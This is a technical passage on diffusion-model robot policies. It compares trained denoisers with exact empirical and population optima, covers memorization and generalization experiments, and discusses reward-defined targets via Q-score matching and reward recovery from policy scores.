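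*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Its data have the same form as the linear expert's, but with vectors instead of single numbers. The output is a linear function of the observation plus Gaussian noise, and each training observation comes with one sample. The network has two layers, and the first is random and fixed. Kim and Lee calculated the network's error in the limit of many dimensions, checked the result with simulations in 256 dimensions, and compared the network with the true denoiser.

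Kim and Lee split the error at new observations into the error in the network's average prediction for an observation and the error in how its predictions vary around that average. Once the network had more than enough parameters to fit the data, making it wider improved the average but shrank the variation below that of the true denoiser. In the limit of infinite width, the average is as accurate as ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), and the variation disappears. They call this "malign generalization".

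In the worked example, the exact denoiser's output varies around $-1$ with a standard deviation of 0.03 at $\sigma = 0.3$. A network with this fault would return almost exactly $-1$ for any noisy action, and the policy would choose nearly the same action every time. This matches neither optimum, because the policy would neither copy a recorded action nor reproduce the expert's variation.

The same thing happened in a more realistic test, when Kim and Lee trained image networks to enlarge tiny pictures of faces. With 8×8-pixel inputs, the networks produced copies of the training images for training inputs. For test inputs, they produced new faces that fitted the input but were nearly identical to each other. With 2×2-pixel inputs, which constrain the face much less, the outputs varied for both training and test inputs. A robot's observations usually narrow down the action a great deal, so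 policies may be closer to the 8×8 case, though nobody can conclude that from face pictures alone.

### An expert with several ways of acting

A mixture of Gaussians can describe an expert with more than one good action. Suppose that in state $x$ the expert chooses option $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then acts with mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s$. All of the $\pi_k$ and $m_k$ may depend on $x$. The noisy density is again a mixture, with each variance increased to $s^2 + \sigma^2$. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) gives the score for equally likely options with a shared covariance. With unequal probabilities, the denoiser is

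$$D^*(a) = \sum_k r_k(a)\,\frac{s^2 a + \sigma^2 m_k}{s^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad r_k(a) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(a;\ m_k,\ s^2 + \sigma^2)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(a;\ m_j,\ s^2 + \sigma^2)}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the probability that the noisy action came from option $k$, and the fraction is the linear expert's denoiser for that option. The formula reduces to the linear-Gaussian case when there is one option, and to the empirical optimum when there is one option per stored action and $s = 0$.

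For an expert who goes left ($-1$) or right ($+1$) with equal probability, the formula simplifies to

$$D^*(a) = \frac{s^2 a + \sigma^2 \tanh\left(a/(s^2+\sigma^2)\right)}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and $a = 0.1$, it returns 0.70. If the only recorded action at this state is $-0.95$, the empirical optimum returns $-0.95$. The two optima differ by 1.65, most of the distance between left and right. The error from using a single recording is small for the linear expert, but it is large here because the recording omits half of the expert's behaviour.

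Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, compared trained networks with exact denoisers on a two-dimensional mixture of ten Gaussians arranged around an ellipse. For each training-set size from 64 to 4,096 points, they trained 1,024 networks, each on its own random sample. They gave all the networks the same noisy input and measured how widely the predictions scattered. They also measured the scatter of the exact empirical optimum across samples of the same size.

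Up to 512 training points, the two scatters agreed to within 8%. The networks' scatter was 14% larger at 1,024 points and 38% larger at 4,096. With small training sets, the predictions differed mostly because the networks were trained on different data. With larger sets, this source of variation shrank in inverse proportion to the number of points, and the networks' approximation errors became comparable to it. Equal scatter does not prove that each network matched the formula for its own dataset. The data also had no observations, so many training points could affect the prediction for each input, unlike in a policy whose training data contain each observation only once.

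### Why the true denoiser has a higher training loss

One might expect the population optimum to have the lowest training loss too, since it describes the expert correctly. It does not. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, prove that, at each noise level, the true score's training loss exceeds the empirical score's by

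$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat p_\sigma}\,\lVert \nabla \log \hat p_\sigma(a) - \nabla \log p_\sigma(a) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat p_\sigma$ is the noisy density of the recorded data and $p_\sigma$ that of the true distribution. This quantity, the Fisher divergence, is positive unless the two scores agree.

The linear expert shows the size of the effect. Suppose the expert demonstrates one action in each of many different states, with $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$ as before. The mean squared errors, in units of the action, are:

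| Denoiser | Error on the recorded actions | Error on new actions by the expert in the same states |
|---|---|---|
| Population optimum | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Empirical optimum | 0 | 0.020 |

The value 0.009 is $s^2\sigma^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. The value 0.020 is $2s^2$, the average squared difference between two independent actions of the expert. The training objective favors the empirical optimum, even though its error in predicting what the expert would do next time is more than twice as large.

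More demonstrations do not close the gap if each brings a new state, but they make the empirical optimum harder for a network to represent. If recorded states are 0.01 apart, the expert's mean action changes by 0.005 from one to the next, while the recorded actions at neighboring states typically differ by about 0.11. To fit them all, the network's output would have to change about 20 times as steeply as the expert's mean action.

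For data without observations, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap for mixtures with well-separated components in $d$ dimensions, where the number of samples may grow up to exponentially in $d$. At low noise, the expected gap is at least of order $d/\sigma^2$ plus the total variance within a component. This growth at low noise is partly due to measuring the gap in score units. For the linear expert, the gap also approaches $1/\sigma^2$ in score units but shrinks towards zero in action units. The actions predicted by the two optima differ most when the noise is high.

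Ye and colleagues also compare the network sizes needed to approximate each score. The network they construct for the empirical score has a parameter count that grows roughly in proportion to the number of training samples, while the size of the one for the true score is independent of the number of samples but grows quickly with the dimension. Both results are upper bounds on the size needed, so they do not rule out a small network that memorizes.

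Their experiments support the same conclusion. They counted a generated sample as memorized if its distance to the nearest training point was at most a third of its distance to the second nearest. On mixtures of eight Gaussians, memorization increased with network size and decreased with training set size. With 10,000 training samples, wider networks generalized better and strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) was harmful. With 3,200 samples, wide networks with light weight decay memorized heavily.

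They then tried to reduce memorization in an image network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures by removing the 20% of its attention heads that contributed least at low noise and training it further. The share of memorized samples fell only from 74% to 69%. Removing heads at random lowered it to 67%, but the images covered less of the data's variety.

### Memorization error and sampling error

A policy can differ from its expert because the network departs from the recorded actions, or because the recorded actions represent the expert poorly. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes with an inequality. It measures the difference between two distributions by the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

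Let $\pi_E$ be the expert's distribution of actions at a training observation, $\pi_\theta$ the trained policy's, and $\hat P_k$ the distribution that gives equal probability to each of the $k$ actions recorded there. The triangle inequality gives

$$\underbrace{W_1(\pi_\theta, \pi_E)}_{\text{policy error}} \ \le\ \underbrace{W_1(\pi_\theta, \hat P_k)}_{\text{memorization error}} + \underbrace{W_1(\hat P_k, \pi_E)}_{\text{data-collection sampling error}}.$$

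The memorization error is zero when the policy reproduces the recorded actions perfectly. By the triangle inequality, the policy error is also at least the sampling error minus the memorization error. If a policy memorizes almost perfectly, its policy error is therefore almost equal to the sampling error, and only recording more actions per observation can reduce it.

In the linear example with the single recorded action $-0.85$, the sampling error is 0.16. A policy that copies the recording has a memorization error of zero and a policy error of 0.16, and these values are swapped for a policy that matches the expert exactly. So an auditor cannot tell from a large distance to the recorded actions alone whether a policy is better or worse than a copy.

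### An experiment with repeated observations

Chew Chia and colleagues tested this with an artificial expert whose distribution they knew. Each observation is a list of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1, but only one of them, $z$, affects the action. The action also has 16 coordinates. The first falls in one of four intervals of width 0.1, centred at $z - 0.45$, $z - 0.15$, $z + 0.15$ and $z + 0.45$. The expert chooses each interval with equal probability. The other 15 coordinates are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. They make copying easy to detect, because an independent action would almost never match a recorded one in all 16.

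Each dataset had 1,000 observation-action pairs in one of three arrangements: 1,000 observations with $k = 1$ action each, 100 observations with $k = 10$, or 10 observations with $k = 100$. The researchers trained the same 3.1-million-parameter diffusion policy for five million steps on each dataset. They then drew 1,000 actions from the policy at each training observation they tested.

A generated action counted as retrieved if its distance to the nearest training action was at most 5% of the typical distance between two of the expert's actions at the same observation. A looser version used 25%. Retrieval was high for all three policies at both thresholds, while almost none of the expert's own new actions met either one. The policies still copied training actions when more actions were recorded per observation.

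**Wasserstein distances.** On the coordinate that matters, the memorization error was small for every $k$. The sampling error fell as $k$ rose, and the policy error fell with it, as expected from the inequality. For $k = 1$, the expected sampling error is the average distance between two independent actions of the expert. Calculated from the four intervals, this is about 0.38, which is larger than the distance of 0.3 between neighbouring intervals. Adding more observations with one action each does not change it.

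**Entropy** measures how evenly each policy divided its valid actions among the four intervals, from 0 (all in one) to 1 (evenly divided). It was 0 for $k = 1$ and 1 for $k = 100$. With 100 draws instead of 10, the $k = 1$ policy found hardly any more of the expert's options. The share of actions outside all four intervals was similar for the three policies, so the extra variety did not come from more invalid actions.

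The researchers also tested the policies at new observations increasingly far from the training data. The policies with $k = 10$ and $k = 100$ stayed closer to the expert than the $k = 1$ policy at every distance, although they gradually lost the four separate options. The $k = 1$ policy still produced almost the same action in every draw at a given observation, but as the distance grew, that action was less often a copy of a recorded one. Kim and Lee similarly found new outputs that hardly vary. At 58% of the new observations, fewer than 15 of the $k = 1$ policy's 1,000 draws were valid. For comparison, an action placed at random between the outer ends of the four intervals would be invalid 60% of the time, because the intervals cover 40% of that range.

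With 100,000 pairs, the $k = 1$ policy now matched the other two in policy error, entropy and the share of invalid actions, and its retrieval was near zero. Its policy error was far below the sampling error of its dataset. By the lower bound, this is possible only if the policy moved away from the recorded actions, so it must have combined information from different observations. For this task and network, recording several actions per observation helped only when data were scarce.

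However, the number of training steps stayed the same, so at 256 pairs per step, training used each pair about 1.3 million times in the small datasets and about 13,000 times in the large ones. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of repeating each pair less often.

Chew Chia and colleagues then tried the idea on a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck in two dimensions. The expert was a motion planner that picks boxes and grasps in random order. They trained one policy on ordinary recordings of whole episodes. For the other, they paused at about one in ten time steps and used the planner to generate ten different plans from the same state. Both datasets had 370,000 samples. In one illustrated state with four possible grasps, ten draws from the ordinary policy all approached the same grasp, while ten draws from the other policy approached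 three different ones.

On 507 test states, the policy trained on repeated queries was closer to the planner's distribution than the policy trained on the ordinary dataset. It also did substantially better when a search procedure simulated several of its proposals and chose the best. Part of the difference in closeness may come from the data format, because the test compared both policies with the planner's plans, while the ordinary dataset contained executed motions. Collecting the repeated plans took about 30 times as much computing.

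## The exact score of a policy defined by a reward

A policy can also learn by trial and error, from a numerical reward instead of an expert. Nobody has samples of the best actions in advance, so behaviour cloning does not apply. However, a standard formula gives the distribution the policy should learn, up to a constant, which is enough to define an exact denoiser.

### From rewards to a distribution of actions

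The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the policy can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual, with later rewards discounted. (The state plays the role of the observation here.) A policy that only maximized $Q$ would always choose the single best action. Many methods therefore add a bonus for variety, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Diffusion Actor-Critic*, do with the objective

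$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\mathcal{H}$ the entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more widely. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and $Q$ now includes future bonuses as well. For a given $Q$, the distribution with the best trade-off between value and entropy is

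$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \int \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)\,da.$$

If one action's reward is 2 higher than another's, the policy chooses it about 7 times as often at $\lambda = 1$ and 55 times as often at $\lambda = 0.5$.

The constant $Z(s)$ is usually too hard to compute, but it does not depend on the action, so it disappears from the score: $\nabla_a \log \pi^*(a\mid s) = \nabla_a Q(s,a)/\lambda$. This is the score at zero noise, but a denoiser also needs the score at every higher noise level.

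### The score at a noisy action

Let $w$ be Gaussian noise with density $N_\sigma(w)$. A noisy action $a$ arises from the clean action $a - w$, so the noisy density is

$$p_\sigma(a\mid s) = \int \pi^*(a-w\mid s)\,N_\sigma(w)\,dw.$$

Only $\pi^*$ depends on $a$ in this integral, and its gradient is $\pi^*$ times $\nabla Q/\lambda$. Differentiating, writing $x$ for the clean action and dividing by $p_\sigma$ turns the remaining factors into the probability of $x$ given $a$:

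$$\nabla_a \log p_\sigma(a\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x Q(s,x)}{\lambda}\ \Big|\ x + \sigma z = a,\ s\right].$$

The score at a noisy action is therefore the average of $\nabla Q/\lambda$ over the clean actions that could have produced it. *Target Score Matching* (De Bortoli, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Target Score Identity and traces it to a 1965 paper. If the noising process also shrinks the clean action by a factor $g$, the score is this average divided by $g$.

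When $Q$ is quadratic, all of this has a closed form. Suppose that $Q = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,a^2$, so the curvature is 4 and the best action is 0, and let $\lambda = 1$. The target is then a Gaussian with variance $1/4$. At $a = 1$, the clean gradient is $-4$. With noise $\sigma = 0.5$, the noisy density has variance $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, so the noisy score at $a = 1$ is $-1/0.5 = -2$. The identity gives the same answer, because the clean actions that could have produced the noisy action $a = 1$ have mean 0.5, and the gradient at 0.5 is $-2$.

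The difference between the two gradients grows with the noise. The last column below shows the result of Tweedie's formula with the clean gradient in place of the noisy score.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Noisy score at $a=1$ | Exact denoiser | Denoiser from the clean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.85 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | −2.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.06 | −15.00 |

If $Q$ has several peaks, the clean and noisy scores can point in opposite directions. Suppose the target puts 10% of its probability near $-1$ and 90% near $+1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $a = -0.5$, the clean score is $-50$, which points towards the nearer peak. With noise of $\sigma = 1$, the score at the same point is $+1.03$, because a noisy action there has a 77% chance of having come from a clean action near $+1$.

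The identity also requires a smooth density, which is a problem for robots whose actions have hard limits. Suppose $Q$ is constant between $-1$ and $+1$, and no actions are allowed outside that range. The average gradient is then zero, but the noisy score at $a = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ is $-1.35$, because all clean actions lie within the limits. Tweedie's formula still holds, so an auditor should compute the average clean action instead of the average gradient.

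### How training methods use this target

Q-score matching trains the policy on the clean gradient. In the version of Psenka, Escontrela and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Diffusion Model Policy from Rewards via Q-Score Matching*, the policy acts and stores what happens, and a second network, the critic, learns $Q$ from the stored rewards. The policy network $\Psi$ then reduces the squared error

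$$\lVert \Psi(s,a) - \alpha\nabla_a Q(s,a)\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$. This is cheap because each update differentiates through one call of the network instead of the whole denoising chain. On simulated control tasks, the method matched and sometimes beat two standard algorithms with simpler policies. Psenka and colleagues prove that an optimal $\Psi$ points along $\nabla_a Q$ wherever that gradient is not zero, but its length may vary from one state and action to another. *Continuous Q-Score Matching* (2025) extends the approach to continuous time and derives $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ as the long-run distribution of actions.

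Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, point out that this training target is the same at every noise level. In the quadratic case, a perfectly trained network would return $-4$ at $\sigma = 0.5$, where the exact noisy score is $-2$. An auditor would find a residual of $-0.5$ even though the network had minimized its own loss. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) similarly criticizes methods based on $\nabla_a Q$, which often ignore the noise level or estimate the score with a bias.

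The clean gradient is, however, the correct target for Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an action a small step along $\nabla_a Q$ and adds a little fresh noise, without a schedule of falling noise levels. *Drift, Then Spread* (2026) proves that, for a fixed critic, these updates converge to $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ as the steps shrink and their number grows. The proof requires a finite $Z(s)$, a twice continuously differentiable critic and a limit on how fast the gradient can push actions outwards. An auditor therefore needs to know which sampler the policy uses before choosing the baseline.

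The reweighted objectives of 2025 aim at the noisy score itself. Ma and colleagues start from a noisy action $a$, draw a candidate clean action $x$ from a Gaussian around it, and weight the candidate's contribution to the loss by its value. In the additive notation, with the network predicting the clean action, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(Q(s,x)/\lambda)\,\lVert D_\theta(a,s,\sigma) - x\rVert^2\right], \qquad x = a + \sigma z.$$

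The best prediction for each $a$ is the weighted mean of the candidates, which is exactly $D^*$ because the candidates have density $\mathcal{N}(x; a, \sigma^2)$ and weights proportional to $\exp(Q(s,x)/\lambda)$. In the quadratic case, the candidates scatter around 1, those closer to 0 get more weight, and the weighted mean is 0.5. On the simulated Humanoid and Ant walking tasks, the method improved on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with Gaussian policies, by more than 120%.

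An auditor can compute the same average without training a network, by drawing many candidates and weighting them by the softmax of $Q(s,x)/\lambda$. This resembles the formula for stored demonstrations, with random candidates in place of recorded actions. De Bortoli and colleagues note that this sampling works well at low noise but can become very variable at high noise. A small $\lambda$ increases the variability: at $\lambda = 0.1$, a candidate whose $Q$ is 1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times its weight, so a single draw can determine the result. *GeMPO* (2026) replaces the exponential with more flexible weights to get around its limitations. A policy trained with different weights can have a different target, and then $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ is no longer the right baseline.

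### A case that can be solved exactly

If the system is linear and the reward quadratic, $Q$ is no longer an unknown. Feng and Wang (2026), in *Amortized Score—Hamiltonian Policy Iteration*, published this result in October 2026 for systems in continuous time. There the Hamiltonian, which is the immediate reward plus the expected rate of change of the value, takes the place of $Q$. Leaving out constant terms, its gradient with respect to the action $u$ is $-R(u + Kx)$, where $x$ is the state, $R$ the cost of large actions and $K$ the gain. The target policy is

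$$\pi^*(u\mid x) = \mathcal{N}(-Kx,\ \lambda R^{-1}).$$

This is the linear-Gaussian expert again, but the reward and the temperature now determine its variance. With $R = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the variance is 0.25, as in the quadratic case above. The denoiser for a Gaussian expert is exact at every noise level.

Feng and Wang also prove that learning can reach this target without approximation error. Their ideal algorithm improves the policy separately at every state, which is impractical in high dimensions, so a practical version adjusts the parameters of one policy and one critic shared by all states. If the policy is Gaussian with a linear mean and the critic is quadratic, the practical version matches the ideal one exactly, and if it converges, it converges to a solution of the Riccati equation, the standard equation for the optimal linear controller. The proof assumes a known model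 of the system, exact averages over actions, and a critic that starts with the correct value of the initial policy. It covers only the scores of clean actions and a policy that outputs its Gaussian directly, so it does not show that a denoising network would learn the exact denoiser. The result still gives auditors a test case in which any residual must come from the network, because the baseline has no learned part.

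### When $Q$ is learned

Outside such special cases, $Q$ comes from a critic, and the baseline is only as reliable as that critic. Suppose the critic in the quadratic case puts the best action at 0.3 instead of 0. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a network that matches the true target has a residual of $-0.15$ against this baseline, while a network that reproduces the critic's error has a residual of zero.

The policy depends on the critic's gradient, so checking that the critic predicts rewards well is not enough. In an experiment with 100 state variables and six controls, Feng and Wang derived the policy directly from each trained critic. Training on values alone gave a value error of 5% but a gradient error of 28%. Adding a correction for the gradient raised the value error to 16% and cut the gradient error to 5%. The second critic's policy was much closer to the optimum. On a scale from 0 (identical)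 to 1 (no overlap), the average difference between the policy's distribution of each control and the optimal one fell from 0.056 to 0.009.

They also split the error in the optimality equation into the gap between the critic's estimate and the policy's actual value, and the policy's distance from the critic's target. A residual against $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ relates only to the second part. Li and colleagues face the same limit with safety. Their target excludes actions that a safety critic classifies as leading to a violation, but that critic is learned, so they measure the trained policy's safety empirically. Even a perfect $Q$ reflects the reward as written, which may not be what the designer wanted.

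### Recovering the value from the score

The relation between score and value also works in reverse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, used it in September 2026 to infer a reward from demonstrations. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\mu$. The optimal policy is then $\mu$ multiplied by $\exp((Q - V)/\lambda)$, where $V$ depends only on the state. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

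$$\nabla_a \log \pi^*(a\mid s) - \nabla_a \log \mu(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

So subtracting the reference policy's score from the trained policy's score leaves the gradient of the value that the policy acts on. If $\mu$ is uniform, its score is zero, so the trained policy's score is already that gradient.

Chen and colleagues train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, then fit a function $Q$ whose gradient matches this difference near the recorded actions. The fit leaves an unknown offset for each state, because adding any function of the state to $Q$ doesn't change its gradient with respect to the action. They estimate the offset from state transitions and from end states, where the value is zero. They then compute the reward as $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted value of the next state.

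Across six tasks, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards averaged 0.85, against 0.76 for the best of eight other methods, and the ordinary correlation averaged 0.77 against 0.69. On Push-T, the two figures were 0.81 and 0.72. The demonstrations came from experts at the tasks being scored, so the results do not show whether the method would find an objective that differs from the stated one.

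The method assumes that the policy is soft-optimal, meaning that it chooses actions with probability proportional to $\mu\exp(Q/\lambda)$, so all spread in the actions is taken to reflect their value. If a person's hand shakes, the recovered $Q$ will be flatter than the person's real preferences. Scores also give only the ratio $Q/\lambda$, so an auditor who does not know the temperature $\lambda$ cannot tell strong preferences at a high temperature from weak ones at a low temperature.

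**Low noise.** The equation holds for clean actions, but a diffusion policy learns noisy scores. In the quadratic case, treating the score at $\sigma = 0.5$ as a clean gradient would give a curvature of 2 instead of 4. On Chen and colleagues' smallest maze, success fell from 98% to 87% when they used four times the noise, and to 68% with eight times. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline on a robot assembly task, where policies trained on the extracted reward succeeded 95% of the time at a noise level of about 0.01 but 73% at about 0.32.

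Very low noise is also risky if the policy has memorized its data. At a recorded observation, the empirical optimum's score is $(A_i - a)/\sigma^2$, which looks like it came from a value function that peaks at the recorded action $A_i$ with curvature $\lambda/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the curvature is 100 regardless of the task. An auditor could mistake this for a strong preference, so it is worth checking whether the inferred curvature grows like $1/\sigma^2$ as the noise falls.

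If a robot usually goes left, either going left is worth more or the reference policy already went left. Chen and colleagues state that demonstrations alone cannot separate these two explanations. They compared a uniform reference with a Gaussian one on three simulated movement tasks. The uniform reference gave higher returns on two tasks, and the Gaussian did on the third. When a policy starts as a clone and is then trained on reward with a penalty for departing from that clone, the clone is the known reference. An auditor with both versions could subtract the clone's score from the trained policy's score to see which changes to an action the reward training favoured.

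The auditor gets a ranking of actions within each state. Ji and colleagues show that this ranking is exact if the score is exact, but that values in different states can't be compared without further information. They also show that if the score is wrong by at most $\eta$ everywhere, the inferred difference in $Q/\lambda$ between two actions is wrong by at most $\eta$ times the distance between them. With $\eta = 0.5$ and actions 2 units apart, the error can reach 1, enough to change the inferred odds by a factor of 2.7.

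A trained network's output may not be the gradient of any function, and the preferences it implies can then be circular, with action 1 better than action 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1. Ji and colleagues prevent this by training a network that outputs a single number and using its gradient as the score. For an ordinary diffusion policy, an auditor can test for the problem by checking whether the matrix of the score's derivatives with respect to the action is symmetric. Every exact score passes this test because it is the gradient of a log-density. If the matrix is asymmetric, the network differs from the exact denoiser for every possible dataset, expert or reward. The test does not require knowing $Q$.

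## When trained diffusion models memorize and when they generalize

A network that minimized its training loss perfectly would match the empirical optimum and could only reproduce its training data. Image generators are trained to minimize the same kind of loss, yet most of what they produce is new. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a leading image model of the time on the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 and found no copies among 10,000 generated images. The trained model was far from the optimum of its own loss, which made it more useful.

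An auditor who measures a residual against the empirical optimum therefore needs to know how large a residual is normal. Most of the evidence comes from image models, where researchers first studied the question.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Gu and colleagues identified copies with the one-third test described earlier, which compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images. They also trained networks on smaller datasets for the same number of passes. Networks trained on 20,000 or 10,000 images still made almost no copies, while those trained on 5,000 or 2,000 made a noticeable number. With ten times as many passes, a network trained on 1,000 images produced copies more than 90% of the time, but one trained on 5,000 still produced far fewer.

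This one-third test is less suitable for robot actions. If the training points are spread evenly around a new point in $d$ dimensions, the test counts it as a copy by chance with probability $(1/3)^d$, which is 11% for a single two-dimensional action. The probability is negligible for 32 independent numbers, but the numbers in an action chunk are strongly correlated, which makes chance matches more likely. The test can also miss real copies when training windows overlap, because a slightly altered copy of one window may be almost as close to the next.

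Gu and colleagues estimated the largest dataset for which at least 90% of a network's output was copied. This limit was about 1,000 images at 32×32 pixels, just over 4,000 at 16×16 and about 8,000 at 8×8. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised the limit from about 1,000 to 5,000 images. Making it deeper raised the limit at first and then lowered it. Even an 8×8 colour image has 192 numbers, six times as many as a Push-T chunk, so a policy might be able to memorize a larger dataset than these image networks could.

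**Labels** greatly increased copying, even when they carried no information about the images. Many image models receive a label along with the noisy image, and the exact conditional denoiser then averages only over training images with that label. When Gu and colleagues assigned random labels to 5,000 training images, the share of copies in the output rose from about 10% with one label to over 90% with 1,000 labels. When each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had its own label, copies made up more than 65% of the output.

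For a policy, an observation that occurs only once in the data is like a unique label. But nearby observations usually call for similar actions, whereas arbitrary labels have no such structure. This may be why Chew Chia and colleagues' policy stopped copying when it had 100,000 unique observations.

Pretraining on billions of images did not prevent copying either. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion's denoising network on 400 new images. When every image had the caption "a picture", 22% of the output was copied, and when the captions named the class, 47% was. With 2,000 images, both figures were below 0.3%. Training only a small set of added weights (a low-rank method called LoRA, at rank 16) produced no copies even with 400 images.

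In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on sets of faces with no image in common, then had both generate an image from the same starting noise. If both networks have learned the underlying distribution, they should produce the same face. This test does not need a threshold for copying. With up to 100 training images each, the networks returned images from their own training sets. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training set.

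Agreement between the two networks shows that the result no longer depends on which images they were trained on, but both could still be wrong in the same way. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore trained networks on artificial images for which the best denoiser is known. The networks were nearly optimal on images made of smooth regions with smooth edges. On some simpler families of images, they kept patterns that the best denoiser would have removed. Such shared errors come from the networks' inductive bias, the kinds of function that their architecture and training favour. Researchers have since proposed theories to predict what form these errors take.

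Wang, Han and Zou (2024) compared trained scores with exact ones in *On the Discrepancy and Connection between Memorization and Generation in Diffusion Models*. They found that the trained scores were smoother, which they say helps the models generalize. At low noise, the exact score changes abruptly wherever the nearest training example changes. A smoother function averages across these boundaries, so generated samples can end up between training examples.

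### When the exact score commits to one example

Even the exact score begins to point to a single training example only partway through sampling. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) used methods from statistical physics to calculate when this happens for large, high-dimensional datasets. In their analysis, a path first settles on a class of images, such as pandas or seashores, and later on one training image. They call this second stage the collapse. Before it, the empirical and population scores are nearly equal at typical noisy points.

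A comparison of volumes gives the noise level at which the collapse happens. Suppose that the data are Gaussian with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ independent dimensions. At noise level $\sigma$, the noisy versions of one example fill a volume proportional to $\sigma^d$. Noisy data from the whole distribution fill a volume proportional to $(s^2+\sigma^2)^{d/2}$. The clouds around $n$ examples can cover this region only if $n\sigma^d$ is at least as large. Once the noise is too low for that, gaps open between the clouds and each path stays in one of them. Setting the two volumes equal and solving for $\sigma$ gives

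$$\sigma_C = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n^{2/d}-1}}.$$

Biroli and colleagues express the result as a time in the noising process, which converts to this noise level. The table shows $\sigma_C$ as a multiple of $s$.

| Data | Dimensions | 1,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T action chunk | 32 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 8×8 colour image | 192 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 14.9 | 11.9 |

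Collecting more data delays the collapse very little. In 32 dimensions, bringing $\sigma_C$ down to $0.1s$ would take about $10^{32}$ examples. Real images and action chunks vary along fewer independent directions than they have coordinates, so their collapse should come later than the values in the table.

Biroli and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained on small image sets (200 or 2,000 images), so that the networks could come close to the exact score. They stopped generation partway, made two copies of the noisy image, and continued each with different random noise. If both copies ended at the same training image, that outcome was already determined before the split. The noise level at which this became common agreed well with the theory.

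Policies are a special case because an observation may occur only once in the data, in which case $n = 1$ and the formula gives an infinite $\sigma_C$. From the first round on, the exact empirical denoiser then returns the recorded action, so it has no early phase in which it agrees with the population optimum.

### Generalizing first and copying later

The exact score explains how copying happens but not why trained networks avoid it. In 2025, two groups independently found that training time explains much of why they do.

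Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a network with 4 million parameters on datasets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces and tested it repeatedly during training. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 310,000 steps for 1,024 images and 9.8 million for 32,768. By these figures, the two times coincide at about 330 images, and a smaller dataset leaves no period in which the network produces good images without copying.

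Wider networks reached both points sooner, in proportion to their width, so this minimum dataset size hardly changed. Gu and colleagues found that wider networks can memorize larger datasets, but they trained all their networks for a fixed number of passes, so some of the wider networks' extra copying may reflect faster learning rather than greater capacity.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same pattern in much larger networks. They trained models with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The losses on training and held-out images fell together at first. After a training time roughly proportional to the number of images, the held-out loss began to rise and the models began to copy training images. By the end of training, between 1% and 100% of the output was copied, depending on the dataset size. The model trained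 on 16,384 images produced its best images when the two losses separated, and it made no copies if training stopped then. Copying was also delayed in proportion to dataset size in text models and in fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion.

Favero and colleagues then repeated the test with two networks, each trained on a separate set of only 2,048 faces. The networks generated nearly identical images until they began copying their training data, and then each network's images moved towards its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had seen networks trained on 1,000 images disagree, but they compared them at the end of training. So networks trained on separate small datasets can agree if training stops early enough.

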